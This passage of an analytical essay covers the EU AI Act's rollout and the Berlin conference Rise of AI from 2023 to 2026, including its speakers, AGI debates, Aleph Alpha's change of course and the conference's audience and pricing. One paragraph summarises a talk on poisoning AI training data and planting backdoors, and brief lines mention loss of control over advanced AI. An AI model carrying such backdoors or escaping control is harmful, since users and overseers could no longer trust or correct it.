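The final Act, published in July 2024 and in force since that August, came close to this solution. It kept the risk levels for uses and added a chapter on general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of such a model must draw up technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk if the training took more than 10^25 computing operations, which only the largest projects reach. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

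The duties for high-risk uses were due to follow in August 2026. Companies were to rely on technical standards for the details, but the two European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, therefore postponed these duties. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices and toys. The amendment did not delay the duties on general-purpose models.

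Bienert had approved of the classes of use but feared the rules for models. The rules for models took effect on time, in a lighter form than the Parliament had wanted, while the EU could not get the rules for uses ready. The survival of the German AI industry doesn't refute his warning, because he was warning about a more sweeping law than the one that passed, and the duties on models have applied for less than a year and a half.

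Zenner's doubts have held up better. Writing common standards for systems as different as exam software and surgical robots has proved hard and slow, though this does not show that it was impossible. According to GZERO Media's *Europe's AI Act*, Zenner said of the lawmakers' motives in 2025, "We wanted to be first with a flashy AI law", but he also insisted that they had designed it to evolve. Others want more than a delay. Raposo (2026) argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment only bought time and left the excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

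### Risk on the programme

Tina Klüwer, who headed a Berlin centre for AI start-ups and had sat on the Bundestag's commission of inquiry on AI, complained to Hahn that people often asked her about risks but that "almost no one asks about the potentials of using AI". That may have been true of the press that spring, but it wasn't true of Rise of AI, where most speakers were there to explain what AI could do for industry, energy or the climate. She added that people already use AI every day, often without any risk arising, but this is little evidence about the risks of much more capable systems.

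The programme did include risks, mostly ones that a company could manage. Mirko Ross, who runs a cybersecurity company, spoke about attacks on AI systems. An attacker can add manipulated examples to the training data so that the model learns something false, or install a backdoor, a hidden weakness to exploit later. Ross said that the industry was in a frenzy and that its neglect of security would bring "a nasty hangover". He also warned that the Act could crush young companies, and cited estimates that almost half of them might count as high-risk. The two warnings are in tension, because the draft required makers of high-risk systems to protect them against this kind of data poisoning.

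Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, was the day's most favourable speaker on the Act. In the abstract of "No one should trust AI", she wrote that trust is a relationship between peers, while AI is a set of techniques for making artefacts. She therefore thought it more sensible to ask who makes an artefact and who can hold its makers to account. She planned to show how the EU's rules were meant to provide transparency and enforcement, and what could go wrong with them.

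The main concern about military use was that it was arriving too slowly. Sandro Gaycken announced a talk on why armed forces and intelligence services were slow to adopt new technology and what to do about it. Rana Gujral was to explain how security services could read emotions from voices, and his abstract included the ethical dilemmas. Guests in Berlin could discuss AI in defence at a table with a member of the German armed forces' innovation unit.

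Energy and sustainability got much more time, with at least six talks. Ralf Herbrich of the Hasso Plattner Institute argued that researchers had concentrated on accuracy and the amount of data, while energy was becoming the real limit. Leif-Nissen Lundbæk and Andreas Grün presented a small language model for recommending videos at the broadcaster ZDF, which in their own tests used two per cent of the energy needed before. Finding a video is much easier than answering any question a user might ask, so this large saving doesn't show that small models could replace large ones in general.

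In the abstract for her talk, "Reduce fear of AI with neuropsychology", Katharina von Knop promised to explain what AI products must offer so that the brain stem, which she held responsible for 98 per cent of decisions, "gladly accepts these solutions". She gave no source for the figure, and the brain stem mainly controls functions such as breathing and heartbeat. She also treated fear of AI as an obstacle to sales and did not consider that some of it may be justified.

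In the spring of 2023, many people thought that some AI was dangerous. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) reported that on 17 April twelve members of the European Parliament called for rules on such AI, after warnings that it could become "dangerously powerful". On 1 May the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton explained in the New York Times that he had left Google and could now speak freely about the dangers.

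At Rise of AI nine days later, no talk was announced as being about loss of control over advanced AI, and Hahn's long report mentions none. Jürgen Schmidhuber could have raised the subject in his closing keynote, "Thoughts on AI". According to his biography in the programme, his main goal since he was about fifteen had been to build a self-improving AI smarter than himself and then retire. The only mention of a machine takeover in Hahn's report comes from Linstädter, who thought it unhelpful to stir up fears of one or try to slow the technology down, and equally unhelpful to play down what AI could do.

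The final Act requires the makers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A Commission text reprinted in EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* lists potential loss of control over a model as one of these risks.

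## Business, sovereignty and what became of the AGI question, 2024 to 2026

The Wi-Fi password at Rise of AI on 15 May 2024 was "Singularity2045", after Ray Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045. Little of the programme dealt with the subject. One of the ten discussion tables before the opening was about science fiction and foresight, but politicians, companies and the armed forces took up most of the main stage.

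### Ministers, soldiers and investors

A draft programme (Rise of AI, 2024) gave fifteen minutes each to Volker Wissing, the federal minister for digital affairs, Bettina Stark-Watzinger, the federal research minister, and Fabian Mehring, Bavaria's digital minister. Stark-Watzinger was to report on Germany's AI strategy, and the other two talks had no titles yet. The three consecutive ministerial talks are a sign of how much standing the conference had gained since c-base, though such short slots suit announcements better than debate.

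Defence was more prominent than the year before. A lieutenant general and a board member of the arms maker Hensoldt were to sit on a 45-minute panel about the "AI arms race".

A press report listed in Rise of AI's newsroom described the day as mainly about the business side of AI, which Germany sometimes finds difficult. Funding was a large part of the difficulty. The OECD found that venture capital for German AI start-ups had grown since 2018 but was still lower than in the United States, China, Britain, India and Israel. Public programmes helped founders at the beginning, but companies often could not get the much larger sums they later needed to grow.

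Peter Sarlin, who spoke on the morning's first panel, "Rising against the giants", headed Silo AI, a Finnish company that built language models for European languages. Two months after the panel, the American chip maker AMD agreed to buy Silo AI for about 665 million dollars. Westerheide had advised parliament in 2017 that large firms should buy start-ups. American firms can follow that advice just as well as European ones, and Europe has more trouble keeping its successful companies than the advice allowed for.

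The Frankfurter Allgemeine asked Westerheide five days before the conference, in the month his book *The AI Nation* was due, whether Germany had already missed the train in AI. The answer depends on whether one means making AI or using it. KfW (2024), the German state development bank, wrote in June that the leading countries' share of the world's AI patents was almost five times Germany's, and that Germany was at a clear disadvantage in AI trade. But it rated German academic research highly and ranked German companies near the front in Europe in using AI. A country can earn a good deal from technology it buys abroad, as German firms do with American software. The argument for sovereignty is that the seller can raise the price or stop selling, and KfW's figures suggest that Germany was exposed to both risks.

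### Aleph Alpha changes course

Aleph Alpha, the German company with the best chance of reducing that dependence, gave up much of the attempt in the same year. Bergen (2024), in *This German startup is Europe's best hope for developing AI advancement*, counted it among the very few start-ups that had seemed to have enough money for powerful generative models. In late 2023 it had announced an investment of more than 500 million dollars. By September 2024 it was moving away from large language models to consulting and PhariaAI, which it calls an operating system for generative AI. Aleph Alpha's head, Jonas Andrulis, explained the change to Bloomberg, as quoted by The Decoder: "Just having an European LLM is not sufficient as a business model."

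Westerheide commented on the change on the news channel ntv on 4 September. According to Rise of AI's summary, he said the sector needed more capital, data and customers, stressed the value of focusing on a niche, and called on the government to digitalise more decisively. The need for customers fits Andrulis's explanation best, since Aleph Alpha had raised more than almost any other European AI company and still could not justify the cost of competing on models. A government that digitalised faster would also buy more from Aleph Alpha, whose new product was meant partly for public authorities.

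At Rise of AI in 2023, Andrulis had warned that regulation might leave Europe dependent on others. A year later he gave market changes and competition from the technology giants as his reasons. He did not mention regulation, which may still have played a part, since companies prepare for a law before it applies. But Mistral in France faced the same law and did far better. heise online's *Upheaval at Aleph Alpha* puts Mistral's value at almost twelve billion euros and Aleph Alpha's at around half a billion, about as much as the investment Aleph Alpha had announced in 2023.

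Aleph Alpha then announced that Reto Spörri and Ilhan Scheer would run the company together from January 2026 and that Andrulis would chair the board. heise online reported in its headline that the founder was leaving and that the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl and has invested in Aleph Alpha, was gaining influence.

PhariaAI can also run other companies' language models. This helps a ministry that wants to keep its documents on German servers, and it is a real form of control. But it gives Germany no say in pre-training, the stage at which Hans Uszkoreit had said the essential decisions are made.

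### Westerheide on AGI, the Emirates and OpenAI

Westerheide's longest published statement of his views from these years is an interview of 20 February 2025 with Aletihad, a state-owned newspaper in Abu Dhabi. In *Shaping the Future of AI*, Hlwani (2025) asked him to define AGI. He called it human-level intelligence, the ability to hold a conversation that nobody can tell from a human one, and again named the Turing test. He said that a genuine AGI could hold intellectual exchanges on a par with Einstein or Hawking, and that none existed yet.

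As in 2017, these are two different standards. Very few people could hold their own with Einstein, so a machine that had to do so would need much more than human-level intelligence. By the first standard, AGI had more or less arrived within about five weeks of the interview. That was when researchers at the University of California, San Diego, reported that people in five-minute text chats took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when the researchers had told it to play a character.

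Asked about Sam Altman's claim that OpenAI was close to AGI, Westerheide replied, "Everyone uses it for marketing purposes only". He thought true AGI was still very far off. Altman had a commercial reason to say otherwise, but that doesn't make his claim wrong. Since then AI systems have solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, so "very far" is hard to defend even by the Einstein standard, although the systems still fail at some things that people find easy. Westerheide's own conference also used such language in its marketing, calling its standard ticket that year the "Singularity Pass".

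He praised the United Arab Emirates for appointing dedicated ministers, investing heavily and offering cheap energy, and recommended it as a model for other countries. In May 2025 OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi, which supports his judgement of the country's ambition. But the project relies on American partners and chips, and the American government keeps a good deal of control because it can refuse to export those chips. If Europe copied the Emirates, it would get more computing power without becoming independent. It also couldn't act as quickly as the Emirati government, which answers to no elected opposition.

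Westerheide placed China second behind the United States in the competition between countries. He said that Europe could eventually overtake China, though not soon, if it invested more, acted faster and became more open. Nearly two years later, there is little sign of this happening, and Chinese developers make the best open models, which anyone can download. Westerheide had rated open models below paid ones, telling Hlwani that they were excellent for education but often lacked the stability and precision that professional users need. Many companies have since built products on them.

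Elon Musk had just led an offer to buy OpenAI. Westerheide called it a tactical move to influence the future of AI, not a genuine proposal. OpenAI's board had rejected the offer by the time the interview appeared, and Musk has not acquired the company. This outcome is consistent with Westerheide's view but doesn't confirm it, because boards also reject serious offers.

His view of ethics had narrowed most. In 2017 he told the Bundestag that it made sense to give machines a principle of doing no harm straight away. In 2025 he said that "AI ethics" often meant complying with regulation, and advised companies to check their training data and build in ethical guidelines from the start. This is sensible advice for a company that sells software, but it does not address the worry that had brought his first guests together, a machine that can outthink the people who check it. He still believed, as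 in 2017, that a model takes on the culture behind its training data, and he now concluded that the Arab world needs its own models.

### Good news from Europe

Westerheide told Hlwani that the theme of the next conference, "Good News from Europe", stood for innovation and international collaboration. The conference took place on 14 May 2025. The organisers wrote in Rise of AI's *Good news from Europe* that guests had explored how Europe could build a "responsible, innovative, and connected AI future". In the interview, Westerheide had been more specific about the good news, listing research talent, plentiful data, innovative companies, some promising models and France's efforts.

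Feiyu Xu, a former head of AI at SAP who spoke at the conference that year, was more cautious. After the American vice-president's speech in Munich had shocked many Europeans, Krell (2025) asked her in *Prof. Dr. Feiyu Xu im Interview* how they should deal with China and the United States. She said Europe first needed a plan for its own success and could then choose partners who complemented it without making it dependent. She placed most of German industry at the end of the value chain, where companies use finished AI applications, and thought Germany could not adopt AI on a large scale without better data, infrastructure and skilled staff.

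Xu did see an opening for German companies. She argued that many industrial uses do not need a huge foundation model because a small one can do a specific job and run on a machine in the factory or hospital. Such a model is cheap, and the company's data need not leave the building. But one of her examples was the distilled model, which developers train to imitate a larger one, and few Europeans build the larger models. Small models therefore make a factory less dependent on a foreign supplier from day to day, though the underlying technology may still come from abroad.

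### The anniversary in 2026

Rise of AI celebrated its tenth anniversary with a dinner on 5 May 2026, the day before the conference. Talks on the main stage covered policy, sovereignty and society, while those on a second stage covered practical uses in companies. A smaller "Cognitive Lab" covered health and policy. At the morning discussion tables, guests talked about computing power, AI agents and how to put AI to use. The organisers had invited back earlier speakers, including Chris Boos, who said in 2020 that machines taking over was not the problem, and Christian Guttmann, who had forecast 133 million new jobs.

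Antonio Krüger, the head of DFKI, said in an opening keynote that Europe had an "AI lift-off moment" because of its talent, infrastructure and industrial data, according to DFKI's *Europe's best chance for AI leadership*. International experts found Europe increasingly attractive. National and commercial projects were adding computing capacity, and the EU planned "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI. Leading industries had spent more than fifteen years digitising their business, and he expected their data to be critical for physical AI, models that control robots and other machines.

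His conditions were that Europe build infrastructure at every level, stay welcoming to foreigners and become much better at turning research into products, especially in trustworthy AI and small language models. He wanted Germany and France to lead, and to work more closely with Canada on reliable AI.

Computing capacity has grown. JUPITER, Europe's fastest supercomputer, opened in Jülich in September 2025. Its roughly 24,000 chips came from Nvidia, an American company, so Krüger was right to insist on every level.

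His claim about data is harder to accept as it stands. In 2024 the OECD recommended that Germany give smaller companies easier access to good data, help firms manage their own data better, and write rules for data that count as trade secrets. These recommendations suggest that Germany's data are plentiful but scattered and locked away. A machine builder may have fifteen years of sensor readings, but a developer who wants to train a general model for robots needs readings from many such firms, which compete with one another. Since September 2025, EU law has given users of connected machines a right to the data those machines produce, which should help, but it does not oblige competitors to pool their data. Whether Krüger's third strength becomes a real advantage therefore depends more on contracts between companies than on research.

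The older questions did come up over dinner. In feedback that Rise of AI later published, the AI entrepreneur Ramin Assadollahi described an evening spent discussing neural architecture, language models and "where all these visions have gone".

### Who is in the room

Rise of AI calls itself Europe's most influential platform for the AI industry. Its 2024 programme named 48 people, 19 of them on the main stage. Going by the posts they held at the time, eight of the 19 came from companies, investors or business associations, and seven from governments, parliaments, the armed forces or the United Nations. Three worked at research institutes or think tanks, and one was a journalist. None of the 19 came from a trade union, a consumer group or a civil rights organisation.

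Fourteen of the 19 worked for an organisation in Germany. Of the other five, Kai Zenner at the European Parliament and Ulrike Franke at the European Council on Foreign Relations are German. The remaining three were Sarlin from Finland, Martina Silov from the Croatian AI association and Irakli Beridze, who worked for the United Nations in The Hague. No French company was on the main stage, although France had Europe's most valuable AI developer.

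Rise of AI was a German conference with European subjects and a few foreign guests, and the organisers have often described it that way. Rise of AI's *The Heart of the AI Ecosystem in Germany* announced the 2025 edition as the cornerstone of the German AI ecosystem, though after the event the organisers called it "the heartbeat of Europe's AI ecosystem". Other organisers in Berlin have drawn more senior European officials. AIDAQ's *Our top speakers* lists a director-general of the European Commission, a deputy director of its AI Office and a vice-president of the European Investment Bank. Rise of AI's claim to be central to Europe is more plausible for its online audience, because anyone in Europe can watch the free stream in English, but the organisers do not publish where viewers live.

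Rise of AI states that 21 per cent of its guests in Berlin are heads of AI, transformation or digitalisation and 11 per cent are professors or senior researchers. These figures are of limited use because the same percentages appear on the pages for 2025, 2026 and 2027, and the 2027 edition has not yet taken place.

A standard ticket for 2026 cost 999 euros plus tax and fees, and the premium ticket, at 1,299 euros, included dinner with the speakers. Early buyers paid 200 euros less for either, and their cheapest ticket on Eventbrite was 980.54 euros with tax and fees. Students, researchers and officials could apply for a discount, which in 2025 was also open to non-governmental organisations. Even 300 full-price tickets would bring in only about 300,000 euros, and some places go to speakers and discounted guests, so the event probably depends heavily on its paying partners.

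The organisers promise partners "premium exposure" to influential companies and decision-makers. Two partners, the software companies ClickHouse and Cloudian, praised the list of potential customers they received, which in Cloudian's case included LinkedIn profiles. Some partners also speak at the conference, including Christian Winterfeldt of Dell and Oliver Stuke of Capgemini, who appear as partners in Rise of AI's feedback and as speakers on the 2026 page.

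The organisers argue that a small, selected audience allows better conversation. The conference has about 300 guests and no exhibition booths, and they say they know of countless cases in which a founder met an investor there or a researcher found a project partner. They report that 89 per cent of those surveyed in 2026 wanted to return. Arik Ott of Siemens Energy called it the best AI conference of the year. Satisfied guests are more likely to answer a survey, and organisers choose which praise to print, but busy executives would be unlikely to keep coming if the event wasted their time.

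The selection of participants still favours industry, because companies can most easily pay for a place and gain most from the contacts. In 2024 one session was about what politicians could do to help the European AI ecosystem and how they could "avoid disrupting it". Thomas Jarzombek, a Christian Democrat member of the Bundestag, was to discuss this with Jörg Bienert, the AI industry's representative, as moderator. Another group was to work on demands to the next European Commission. A trade association could reasonably do both, but the industry's dominance matters more at a conference advertised as the place where European AI policy "is discussed before it is decided", because hardly anyone was present who would be affected by the decisions but does not sell AI.

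Exceptions among the 2026 speakers included Carla Hustedt of the Mercator foundation, who works on the effects of digital technology on society, and Eva Gengler, the founder of feminist.AI. The free stream also lets the public hear what people say on stage, which many industry events do not allow, but it cannot include the conversations at dinner. For 2027 Rise of AI has renamed the dinner the "Leadership Dinner" and promises five hours with executives, investors and policymakers. Guests get in by invitation, through certain partner packages or with a premium ticket, which now costs 1,499 euros.
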